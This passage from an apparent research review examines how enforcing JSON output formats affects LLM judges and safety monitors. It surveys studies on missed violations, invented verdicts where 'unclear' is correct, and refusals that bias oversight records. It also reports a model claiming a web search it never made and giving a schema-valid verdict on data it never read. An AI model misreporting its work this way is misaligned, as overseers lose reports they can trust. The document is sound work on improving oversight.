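GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, but its accuracy still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. When Fan's prompt required the same content in ordinary prose, accuracy was 53.7%, so about 9 of the 28 points lost came from the extra demands and 19 from putting the content into JSON. A lighter schema with a single reasoning field barely lowered accuracy (58.3% against 59.0% in a separate run). The model also scored higher in JSON mode without the long list of fields (51%) than with the long list and no enforcement.

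Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared unaffected by the format, scoring 88.7% in heavy JSON and 89.3% in free text. But when Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan blames a change on the provider's servers. If that is right, a format can start reducing a monitor's accuracy without any change to the monitor's code. If it is wrong, Sonnet was never as robust as the first runs suggested. Either way, I would not treat it as settled that newer closed models are safe.

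A format request can also shift answers when none of them is wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave 44 models open choices such as "Name a tree", once in prose and once with a request for a data format like JSON. The format request moved answers towards the most common one. Average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The shift was individually significant for only six models, all towards the common answer, and the most distinctive models shifted most. Some oversight systems use several different judges, hoping that one will notice what the others miss. Nobody has shown that verdicts shift in the same way, but if they do, a shared format would make such a panel less varied than it looks.

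### A proof that enforcement cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Lee and colleagues. They argue that enforcement, properly compared, does no harm at all, and the proof of their theorem is short. Fix the prompt and the reasoning that the model has already written. Let y be the right answer, made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and let hᵢ be all the text before tᵢ. Writing freely, the model produces y with probability

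P(y) = p(t₁ | h₁) × … × p(tₙ | hₙ).

Masking divides each factor by the feasible mass α(hᵢ), so the new probability of the right answer is

Q(y) = P(y) / A(y), where A(y) = α(h₁) × … × α(hₙ).

No feasible mass exceeds 1, so A(y) is at most 1 and Q(y) is at least P(y). Q(y) equals P(y) only when the mask removes no probability along the way to y. Expected accuracy on a question is the probability of the right answer, so enforcement cannot lower it.

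The proof needs the schema to permit y. If it doesn't, Q(y) is zero.

The conclusion also holds for software that always takes the most probable token. If such software reaches the right answer when the model writes freely, every token of that answer was the most probable at its step. The mask permits all of them, so they stay the most probable and the software gives the same answer.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and switched enforcement on and off. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on GSM8K, the last-letter puzzle with four names and with eight, and the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In some runs, an eleventh open model with 32 billion parameters converted free answers into the required format. Enforcement that combined format and validity constraints matched or beat the unconstrained runs across the models and tasks.

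Some gains from enforcement are very large, such as Gemma 2's rise from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K in JSON. That gain came from parsing rather than better arithmetic, since software could parse only 0.2% of the model's replies without enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as a failure if the model wraps correct JSON in code-block marks or puts it after an explanation. They defend this as the literal reading of the instruction, but many production parsers would accept such replies, so a more forgiving parser might have captured much of the gain without enforcement.

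On the four-name puzzle, when models reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, enforcing the JSON format alone changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. Requiring exactly four letters as well raised accuracy by a further 1.0 to 17.4 points. In one case, the model listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter requirement changed this to "oyaa".

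That second gain will not carry over to most judges. The four-letter rule helps the model by excluding many wrong answers. A schema with the labels true and false doesn't help in this way, because the wrong verdict fits it as well as the right one.

In a small test that comes closer to a judge's task, four models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, with and without a constraint that allowed only those two words. Accuracy was identical for three models and 0.2 points higher for the fourth. The researchers then left the prompt asking for "Positive or Negative" but had the software accept only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. This does not contradict the theorem, since the schema no longer permitted the answer that the prompt asked for. But the mistake is easy to make in practice, such as when someone renames a monitor's labels in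 the schema and forgets to change the prompt.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem is correct, but it promises less than "enforcement does no harm" suggests. Masking also raises every wrong answer w that the schema permits, and the odds become

Q(y) / Q(w) = P(y) / P(w) × A(w) / A(y).

The odds stay the same only if A(w) and A(y) are equal, and for the invented monitor in the masking example they were not.

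Out of 100 real violations, that monitor catches 11 more with masking and wrongly clears 38 more, while the number of unreadable replies falls from 49 to zero. If those replies would otherwise have gone to a person who always decides correctly, masking avoids 49 reviews but lets through 38 violations that the person would have caught. It is then worthwhile only if the burden of a review is more than about 78% of the harm of a missed violation. For most monitors, the burden is far smaller than that.

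The theorem misses this cost because it counts unreadable replies as wrong.

The same gap appears when the right answer is to abstain. In the log-deletion example, the right answer was "unclear", which the schema did not permit. Enforcement prevents the model from giving that answer, and without enforcement this scoring marks it wrong for not fitting the expected format. Measured accuracy is zero in both cases, so the comparison shows no loss from enforcement, although a person reading the replies would see that the unenforced one was honest and the enforced one was an invented verdict. The theorem covers such cases again if the schema includes an abstention label.

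The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it applies to a judge that reasons freely and then fills in an enforced label. It does not strictly cover a judge that writes its reasoning inside the enforced JSON, because the mask is active during the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of thought the constraint removes.

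In the experiments, SmolLM3 followed an unenforced request for JSON on the eight-name puzzle 97.6% of the time, so its output was readable, but it got nothing right. When it reasoned in free text and wrote the JSON at the end, it got 14.4% right. Neither run used enforcement, so this supports the main claim of Lee and colleagues that the damage can be complete before any mask is applied.

### Small effects in larger models

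Two further studies include larger commercial models, and both find little change. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, test how well models copy facts from a source into JSON fields. In a side experiment on 115 meeting transcripts, they kept the schema in the prompt and switched the provider's enforcement on. The share of correct values barely moved:

| Model | Valid replies, off → on | Correct values, off → on | Correct values per valid reply, off → on |
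|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. This corrects for the fact that Singh and colleagues give an invalid reply zero for all its values, so better formatting raises the score by itself. After this correction, enforcement changed the score by less than a point for all three models. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid replies with enforcement on. Replies that hit the 2,048-token limit might explain this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The task was also to extract facts from a transcript, so the results may not apply to judging what those facts mean.

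In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mainly study the format instruction. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML (another notation for labelled data), keeping the requested content the same and varying the role the prompt assigned to the model. They then tested whether the format, the role or both had a causal effect on the answers. Their main finding was that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

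The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. The format made a significant difference in two pairs at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one and two respectively, so there is hardly any sign of an effect. Of the two pairs significant at 5%, one showed a loss, from 99.2% to 96.5% on shuffled objects in JSON, and the other a gain, from 94.0% to 97.7% on last letters in YAML.

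Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing that it is close to zero, though. GPT-4o scored above 93% in plain text on three of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, and some of the tests could not have detected a moderate change. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most relevant task for judges is probably fact-checking, where GPT-4o scored 69.3% in plain text and between 68.9% and 71.3% in the three formats.

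These results fit neither side of the dispute very well, since for GPT-4o the format instruction did almost no harm either. Smaller models were more sensitive, with format or role effects in 7 of 24 cases. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was consistently resilient.

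## The case for strict schemas: unreadable replies also bias oversight

Without an enforced format, some of a judge's replies will contain no verdict that software can read. If these replies were a random sample, losing them would only make an estimate less precise. But a judge may fail to give a readable verdict more often on long, strange or harmful cases, which would bias any estimate based on the remaining verdicts.

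Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 actions, of which 100 are violations (invented figures). Software can read its verdict on 98% of the harmless actions but only 80% of the violations, and every readable verdict is right. The record then contains 80 violations among 962 verdicts, which is 8.3% instead of 10%. In general, let π be the true share of violations, r₁ and r₀ the readable shares for violations and harmless actions, and r the readable share overall. Dropping the unreadable replies shifts the measured rate by

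π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀) / r.

Judging more actions doesn't reduce the error, because the formula doesn't depend on their number. If a judge's verdicts were lost evenly, losing a quarter of them would cause no bias.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a different task, filling in JSON from PDF documents. Among replies that fitted the schema, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of six models (80.4%). But only 13 of its 35 replies fitted, and 10 of those were for credit agreements, the easiest of the five document types. When unusable replies counted as failures, GPT-5 came fourth.

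### A judge that lost a quarter of its verdicts

Ayyagari provides the clearest evidence that enforcing a schema can restore missing verdicts. In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers in free text and was supposed to end with A, B or tie. Software could read a verdict in about 76% of its replies, compared with nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Ayyagari then enforced a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict. In the main study, each of four judges gave valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time on every benchmark it completed.

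The 24% failure rate is not typical of Gemini, though. Ayyagari had set its thinking budget, the number of tokens it can use to reason before replying, to the minimum of 128. At this setting, some replies apparently became repetitive and reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict. Ayyagari expects that a standard budget would remove most of these failures. The budget stayed at 128 in the main study, so enforcement solved the problem without a larger budget. The reason is unclear, since a model can also repeat itself inside a JSON text field.

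The pilot doesn't show that the missing verdicts caused bias, either. Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts where the failures were concentrated.

A readable verdict can still be unstable. Ayyagari measures this with a flip rate, the share of all pairs of runs on the same item that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if a judge answers A seven times and B three times, 21 pairs disagree and the item's flip rate is 47%. With the schema enforced, Gemini's average flip rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, was 4.9%. Its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of items, and on those items about 40% of pairs disagreed.

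These flips mostly cancelled out in the totals. Across all ten runs and all four judges, no chatbot's overall result against the reference model switched between winning and losing. Stable totals are little help to a monitor, however, because it acts on each verdict separately. And missing verdicts that cluster in one kind of case don't cancel out even in the totals.

### Parsers reject some models far more than others

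MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* shows how uneven the losses can be. MedVision is a benchmark in which models measure and locate things in medical images. Its parser accepts an answer only if it appears between two specified tags. The developers had another language model search the full text of 18 models' replies for the answer.

| Task | Replies | Rejected by strict parser | Worst model | Readable answers after re-reading |
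|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% | 98.4% |

On tumours and lesions, Llama's "success" rose from 14.5% to 97.9% after re-reading. "Success" evidently means that the software found an answer, whether or not the measurement was right, because the overall rate before re-reading (77.0%) is what remains after the parser rejects 23.0%. These are test answers rather than verdicts, but anyone who compares several judges through one strict parser could make the same mistake and end up measuring which judges use the right tags.

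In MedVision, a second model re-reads rejected replies. It has to quote the passage that contains the answer, and software copies the digits from the original reply, so the model can't invent a number. Re-reading recovered more than half of the rejected answers on every task, so a better parser might seem to make enforcement unnecessary.

Verdicts are harder to recover because the reader may have to interpret an argument. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), three open models read other models' analyses of whether code had a security flaw. When an analysis included a line stating its verdict, the readers' labels nearly always matched it. About 5,200 analyses had no such line, and the readers labelled between 44% and 57% of them "vulnerable", depending on the reader.

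One of the analysing models wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs and scored 0.006 for getting both right. The readers agreed with its verdict lines only about two-thirds of the time, which raised the score to between 0.16 and 0.18. Either its analyses contradicted their own verdict lines, or the readers substituted their own judgment. This is a good argument for a required verdict field, provided the schema has a label for what the judge concluded, because the judge then chooses the label itself and nobody has to infer it.

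### When unreadable replies do little harm

Other studies lost some judgments without much effect on their results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven judges, and 94.2% of the judgments were readable. Most of the unreadable ones came from the smallest judge, for which 23% were unreadable. The choice to count unreadable judgments as positive, count them as negative or drop them changed a judge's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven judges.

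*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests how judges react to altered inputs. For each judge, fewer than 3% of scores were unreadable, and the rate of each type of failure on the altered inputs was within a percentage point of the rate on the originals. Dropping the unreadable replies should therefore have had little effect on the comparison, as the formula predicts when the readable shares are equal.

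Free text can also work without losing any replies. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway eight models' decisions to approve or deny a request. Over 5,760 trials, the stories' effect differed by only 0.2 percentage points between free text and a JSON schema, and the parser found a decision in every free-text reply. But it found an explicit label in only 61.9% of them. For the rest, it used looser rules, such as taking the first match, so it could have misread some of those decisions.

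Most newer models rarely produce invalid JSON, even when nothing enforces the format. Singh and colleagues found invalid syntax in under 2% of replies for 19 of 21 models, although GPT-OSS 20B reached 13.2%. Incorrect values were a much bigger problem. Even models whose replies fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

A failure rate of 1% or 2% is small for a benchmark but may not be for a monitor. If one action in a hundred is a violation, a monitor that loses 1% of its verdicts could in principle lose the verdict on every violation. To decide whether enforcement is worthwhile, the developer therefore needs to know which cases failed as well as the overall failure rate.

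### Refusals remain

The best evidence that missing verdicts cluster in harmful cases concerns refusals, which schema enforcement doesn't prevent. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify videos and return JSON. In their main set-up, Google's safety filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 videos, 23 of which they could link to the search that returned them. The filter blocked about 4.8% of videos from searches for nudity and 2.6% from searches for sexually suggestive content, but almost none from searches for gambling, drugs or dangerous challenges.

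The audit therefore undercounts the most explicit material. The effect on its headline rates was small, since counting all blocked or unreadable videos as harmful, or all of them as harmless, changed those rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. The estimates for nudity are less certain.

Two studies with Claude as the judge had the same problem:

- In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a JSON-only output schema but still refused to judge 34 of 800 exchanges. A native speaker labelled those by hand.
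- In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whichever model had answered them. The software averaged the other four, and the original report gave no sign that anything was missing.

Developers can miss this risk if they test the format on harmless material. Biskupski and Kleber tested the format on 15 inoffensive examples and kept only the models that produced valid JSON at least 90% of the time, which left 30 of the 37. They later had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful.

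### Valid structure with missing or empty contents

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt or preparing calls to software tools. Without schema enforcement, four of the models produced replies that fitted the schema on 11 or 13 of the tasks, whereas all five did so on all 14 with enforcement.

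Enforcement also improved the contents of the replies, contrary to what Ray found for small models in *The Constraint Tax*. The score of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with one enforcement program. Its replies had not fitted the schema on three tasks out of 14, and the gain almost exactly equals that share. The other three models' gains also match the share of tasks on which their replies had not fitted. Enforcement seems to have turned unusable replies into correct ones, for example by making models write prices as numbers instead of text. The results may differ from Ray's because many of Chavan's tasks involved copying or arranging information, while Ray's problems mostly had to be worked out.

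A schema can't detect the errors that remained. One task required both a web search and an email. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters requested only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required only one action. The small Llama model requested both when one program enforced the schema, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A monitor's explanation could be just as meaningless and still pass validation.

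### Schemas that enforcement cannot handle

Enforcement can also cause missing outputs, because providers support only part of the schema language. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 extraction attempts with the providers' enforcement switched on, and the share of valid replies fell from 51% to 37%. Most of that drop came from one schema for résumés. It had produced 26 valid replies without enforcement, but every provider rejected it when asked to enforce it. On the other four schemas, valid replies fell only slightly, from 81 to 77.

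GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. That seems unlikely, because the masking software runs outside the model. Also, the scores of the other three models that could process the credit agreements changed by less than 4 points, and two of them rose.

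Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who also wrote *The Format Tax*, ran a larger comparison in their 2025 workshop paper *Good-Enough Structured Generation*. They measured coverage, the share of 9,558 real schemas for which a model produced a valid reply. Besides enforcement, they tried checking each reply afterwards and sending any errors back to the model, with up to five retries.

| Model | Enforced | Unenforced, first attempt | Unenforced, after retries with errors |
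|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% |

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports about 95% coverage overall from checking replies and feeding back error messages, compared with as little as 50% for some popular enforcement tools. The checking and feedback typically added one to three seconds. Retrying without the error messages worked nearly as well, and the messages helped mainly with the hardest schemas.

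These results are less damaging to enforced verdicts than they look. GPT-5 nano's enforced coverage ranged from 9.5% on the most complex schemas from GitHub to 97.0% on an easier collection, and a monitor's schema usually has only a few simple fields. A developer would also normally notice a rejected schema at the first test, because both Anthropic and AWS return an error for unsupported features.

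Numerical limits are a more practical problem for monitors. Anthropic does not enforce minimum or maximum values, so a suspicion score meant to run from 0 to 100 could come back as 250. Most of its software helpers move such limits from the schema to the field's description, and some check the reply afterwards. Developers who enforce the schema therefore still need to check the finished reply. Coverage measures only whether a reply fits the schema, and a retry that fixes the format may change the verdict.

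## Whether the constraint removes answers: abstention and forced verdicts

Both sides of the dispute over enforcement exclude validity constraints, such as a rule that the verdict must be true or false, from their conclusions. Lee and colleagues found that enforcement does little harm once the prompt asks for a format, but they warn against extending that result to function calling, where the constraint also affects which answers are correct. The proof that enforcement is harmless assumes that the schema permits the right answer. A true-or-false rule most easily removes the conclusion that neither label fits.

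### When the schema makes the right reply impossible

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes the most extreme case. A company's own agent could call tools such as web search, but it never searched when it also had to deliver its report in a fixed JSON schema. Li, Zhang and Lv then tested six open-weight models (20 to 397 billion parameters) and GPT-5.4-mini on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company is legitimate. Without the schema, every model called a tool in every run. With the schema enforced, the six open-weight models made no tool calls, while GPT-5.4-mini still called a tool in every run. Each model had only five runs per setting, but that is enough for an all-or-nothing result that repeats across six models.

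This happens because a Qwen model calls a tool by writing a special marker that starts with an angle bracket, and the mask for a JSON object allows only a brace at the start of the reply. An angle bracket can appear inside a JSON text value, contrary to what Li and colleagues say, but the software would treat it as text there and not run it as a call. The mask is also why setting the interface to require a tool call made no difference. Further training on 6,000 examples didn't help either, because training changes the model's probabilities and the mask overrides them afterwards. GPT-5.4-mini may have avoided the problem because OpenAI's software handles tool calls separately from the final reply, but the experiments don't test this.

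The replies still fitted the schema. One model returned empty lists. Another filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and some replies set a field called `need_search` to true although no search followed. A monitor that can open log files before it judges could fail in the same way, returning a schema-valid verdict about a file it never read. The remedy is to let the model use its tools without the schema, then call it again with the schema and without the tools. This added a model call but raised tool use from 0% to 100% of sessions in the company's system. The fault is also easy to detect by running one case that nobody could judge without a lookup and checking whether the lookup happened.

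Banning a word does less damage than banning an action, as long as the schema allows another word with the same meaning. In the film-review test described earlier, where Nguyen and colleagues banned the labels that the prompt asked for, two of the four models more than doubled their errors, but even the weakest model classified 76% of the reviews correctly. Nguyen and colleagues find this promising for content filtering, because the models usually kept the right sentiment without the usual word. The models could write "Favorable" instead of "Positive", but a schema that allows only true and false leaves them no way to express "unclear".

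### Declining when "None" is still on the list

*Repair, Not Improvement* tests a milder constraint, one that leaves the option to decline in place. It uses 200 user requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing software tools. Each request appears twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten candidates that don't fit, where the right answer is "None". The prompt tells the model to answer "None" if no tool applies. Three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) answered in English and Korean under three conditions, with the prompt identical down to the last character:

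- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **Short:** the software stopped the reply at the end of its first line.
- **Enforced:** the reply was again one line, and the software allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

Most earlier experiments compared only a free reply with an enforced one. But enforcement does two things at once: it limits which tokens the model can write, and it ends the reply as soon as the answer is complete. The short condition separates these effects. The changes, in percentage points, were:

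| Model and language | Correct abstentions: effect of the short reply | Correct abstentions: further effect of the list | Correct abstentions: total | Correct tool choices: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
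| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Enforcement changed correct abstention by between −29.5 and +1.5 points compared with free replies. Four of the five losses were statistically significant, and the single gain was not. Tool choice improved every time. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would turn enforcement on without noticing that the model had become worse at declining.

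The largest gains in tool choice are weak evidence about judgment. When the 4B model wrote freely, it often named several tools, and the scoring counted such replies as wrong. In English, stopping the reply at the first line accounts for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained, before any list was applied.

Across all models and both languages, adding the list also turned 698 wrong replies into correct abstentions, counting repeated runs of the same request separately. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none had been a correct decision that the scoring rule was too strict to accept. So the list mostly produced an answer where there had been none, rather than uncovering a judgment the model had already expressed.

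The published accuracies imply that the list also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong answers, a third of the correct abstentions in the short condition. Since the list permits only tool names and "None", each of these wrong answers was a well-formed request for an unsuitable tool.

This seems to contradict the proof that masking cannot lower accuracy, since the prompt stayed the same and the list included the right answer, but the scoring probably explains it. A free reply counted as a correct abstention if "None" came before any tool name, even among other words, whereas the list allowed only the bare word. The software always took the most probable token, so a reply that began with a plain "None" should have stayed "None" under the mask. The abstentions lost under the mask must mostly have begun some other way, and the mask forced a different beginning, often the start of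 a tool's name.

The probabilities partly support this. In the two larger models, an abstention was more likely to break when the list removed more first-token probability (one minus the feasible mass). The smallest model showed no such pattern. Developers who want a model to be able to abstain have to put that option in the schema in the form the model would naturally write, since including it in some other form may not be enough.

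*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in older models. Enforcing a list of tool names cut Qwen2.5-3B's correct abstentions on MetaTool from 83.6% to 60.9%. On another benchmark, where format errors had been the main problem, enforcement raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct tool choices from 49.5% to 78.1%.

These models are all small, and they were choosing tools, not monitoring. *Repair, Not Improvement* also had them continue raw text rather than answer in the chat format that developers normally use. In that format, the same models gave far fewer unreadable replies, and the two larger ones abstained more accurately. The direction of the error might also differ in monitoring. The models in these experiments moved from declining towards acting, but a monitor without an "unclear" option could move towards false alarms or towards missed violations, and the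 experiments don't show which.

### Reading a verdict from a judge that has not given one

In the chat format, the Qwen3 models tended to repeat part of the question before answering, so restricting them to a list of permitted answers would have ruled out at least 85% of the first-token probability in the median case. The forced verdict would then depend on how the small remaining probability was split between the labels.

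Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how reliable such a choice is when the model is a judge. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters compared pairs of responses, and the prompt asked for exactly one character, such as X or Y. The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways. The first, a forced reading, takes whichever of the two labels has the higher probability at the first token, even if the judge was about to write something else. A schema that puts the verdict first has the same effect, provided each label is a single token. The second method lets the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and looks for a stated conclusion.

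To test for position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the winner changed. A fair judge should pick the same response in either order.

On 924 pairs, all judged by Qwen3 models, the judge would not have opened with a verdict in at least one of the two orders. Swapping the order changed the winner on 829 of these pairs (89.7%) under the forced reading, and on 439 (47.5%) when the judge could finish writing. With two labels and no ties, the winner changes only if the judge picks the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 cases that was the first position, so the forced reading of these pairs mostly recorded which response the judge had seen first.

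Yet the choice of method hardly affected accuracy, which changed by less than a point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, test and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. This is because the judges couldn't identify the better response in these pairs with either method. Suppose the better response comes first half the time. A judge that always picks the first response is then right half the time, and so is one that picks at random. But swapping the responses changes the winner every time for the judge that always picks the first, and only half the time for the one that picks at random. The 47.5% measured after free writing is close to what random picking would give.

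The forced reading therefore misleads an auditor more than a user. A user who only wants to know how often the judge is right gets nearly the same figure from both methods, but the methods give very different figures for position bias. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the winner changed on 73.1% of pairs with forced readings, and on 51.1% when the software let the judge keep writing whenever it had not opened with a verdict. An auditor might reject the judge for strongly favoring the first position, or spend time correcting it, when much of the apparent preference came from the way the software read the verdict.

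As a user, I would not find this very reassuring, though, because accuracy holds up only if the better response is equally likely to come first or second. A pipeline that compares an agent's new answer with a trusted reference in a fixed order would favour whichever answer it always shows first when the judge is undecided.

The rate at which a judge opens with a verdict is hard to predict. Qwen3-8B did so in both orders on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, but on 67.6% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar, whose comparisons are shorter and simpler, it did so on every pair. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, although Villuri and colleagues cite an earlier test with a multiple-choice prompt in which only 9.5% of the same model's first tokens were valid answers. A developer therefore can't take this rate from someone else's study. Measuring it requires one pass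 through the model per prompt and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the software only checks whether the most probable first token is one of the labels.

The same check can save computation. If software accepts the first token when it is a verdict and otherwise lets the judge keep writing, it needs full replies for only about 14% of the prompts in these tests. It would still misread some judgments, because a judge can open with one label and reach the other by the end of its reply, which happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge opened with a verdict.

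These results are limited because only the Qwen3 judges failed to open with a verdict often enough to study, and the method requires probabilities that commercial models don't provide. A monitor also usually assesses a single action, so it has no first position to fall back on. It might fall back on a label such as "no" instead, but Villuri and colleagues did not test single-item verdicts. Anthropic's one-word check in Claude Code is built for short answers, so it may open with a verdict almost every time.

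### Blank answers that become guesses

*Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) helps show how good any answers are that enforcement supplies where the model had none, though its figures are easy to misread. Qwen3-1.7B attempted the 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The software kept up to eight attempts per question, and a second model, trained to recognize right answers, selected one. In the enforced version, the software began from the same sampled text and made each attempt produce an option letter.

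| Measure on GPQA Diamond | Free | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt gives the right letter | 20.7% | 75.3% |
| The selected attempt gives the right letter | 17.2% | 29.8% |

The first row shows a large gain in the share of questions with at least one attempt that was both readable and right, not in the share of readable answers, which Ma and colleagues don't report for this test. Guessing also raises the first row's figure. Eight random letters would include the right one 90% of the time, and five would include it 76%, about as often as the enforced attempts did.

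Enforcement raised the number of questions with a right letter somewhere among the attempts (first row) from 41 to 149, a gain of 108. It raised the number with a right final answer (second row) from 34 to 59, a gain of 25, which is about 23% of the first gain. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but it isn't the accuracy of the added answers, because the selector may also have changed its choice on questions that already had a right letter.

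The final accuracy, 29.8% on 198 questions, is better evidence. It is within sampling error of the 25% expected from guessing, so this test does not show that the enforced system did better than guessing. The free version scored below 25% because many of its attempts gave no readable letter and counted as wrong. The 12.6-point improvement was statistically significant, but enforcement could have produced all of it by replacing unreadable answers with guesses.

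This doesn't happen everywhere. On 512 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options, enforcement raised final accuracy from 22.7% to 30.3%, far above the little more than 10% expected from guessing. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge about many of the questions, and some of the answers enforcement recovered reflected it. Many blanks may also have been unfinished attempts rather than signs of doubt, since Ma and colleagues' usual set-up stopped each attempt after 128 tokens.

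Replacing a blank with a guess can only raise a benchmark score, but it can make a monitor less useful because the record no longer shows which answers are guesses and which are judgments.

### What an "unclear" option can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy is to add a label such as "unclear" to the schema, which would allow the right answer in the log-deletion example. The prompt should name the same label. Otherwise the judge may start to write "There is not enough evidence", the mask will block "There", and the software will pick a label by its first token, as apparently happened with many of the broken abstentions.

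Judges given the option to abstain seem to use it appropriately, at least sometimes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) let judges answer that a criterion did not apply or that they could not assess it. Most of these abstentions came from one set of chatbot conversations, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, whether the chatbot recovered from errors. That question presumably has no good answer if the chatbot made no error. Different judges also tended to abstain on the same conversations, which would be unlikely if they were abstaining at random. One judge gave a verdict on this criterion for seven conversations, wrongly answering "No" each time.

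But a judge can also choose this option in cases it could have settled. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the prompt causes some abstentions. Its tests add "Unknown" to a question's possible answers and vary the option's wording and form, for example by calling it "Indeterminate" or giving it a letter. The fact-checking results described earlier are consistent with this, since one Qwen3 model greatly overused "not enough info". A high rate of "unclear" is therefore evidence of a careful judge only if the cases really are unclear.

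Judges also disagree about how much doubt justifies abstaining. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had people and two families of models, Claude Opus and GPT, read other models' answers to moral questions and record whether each answer took a side. On a sample weighted towards borderline cases, the human reader and Opus both found a definite side in 91 answers, and they agreed on the side every time. Readers differed on whether an answer had taken a side at all. If monitors behave similarly, replacing one model with another could change how many cases go to a person, even if the two models agree whenever both give a definite verdict. That would matter for staffing, and comparing only definite verdicts, as is usual, would not reveal it.

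Whether more abstentions are worthwhile depends on what they cost. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses a simple formula:

loss = P(wrong) + c × P(abstain),

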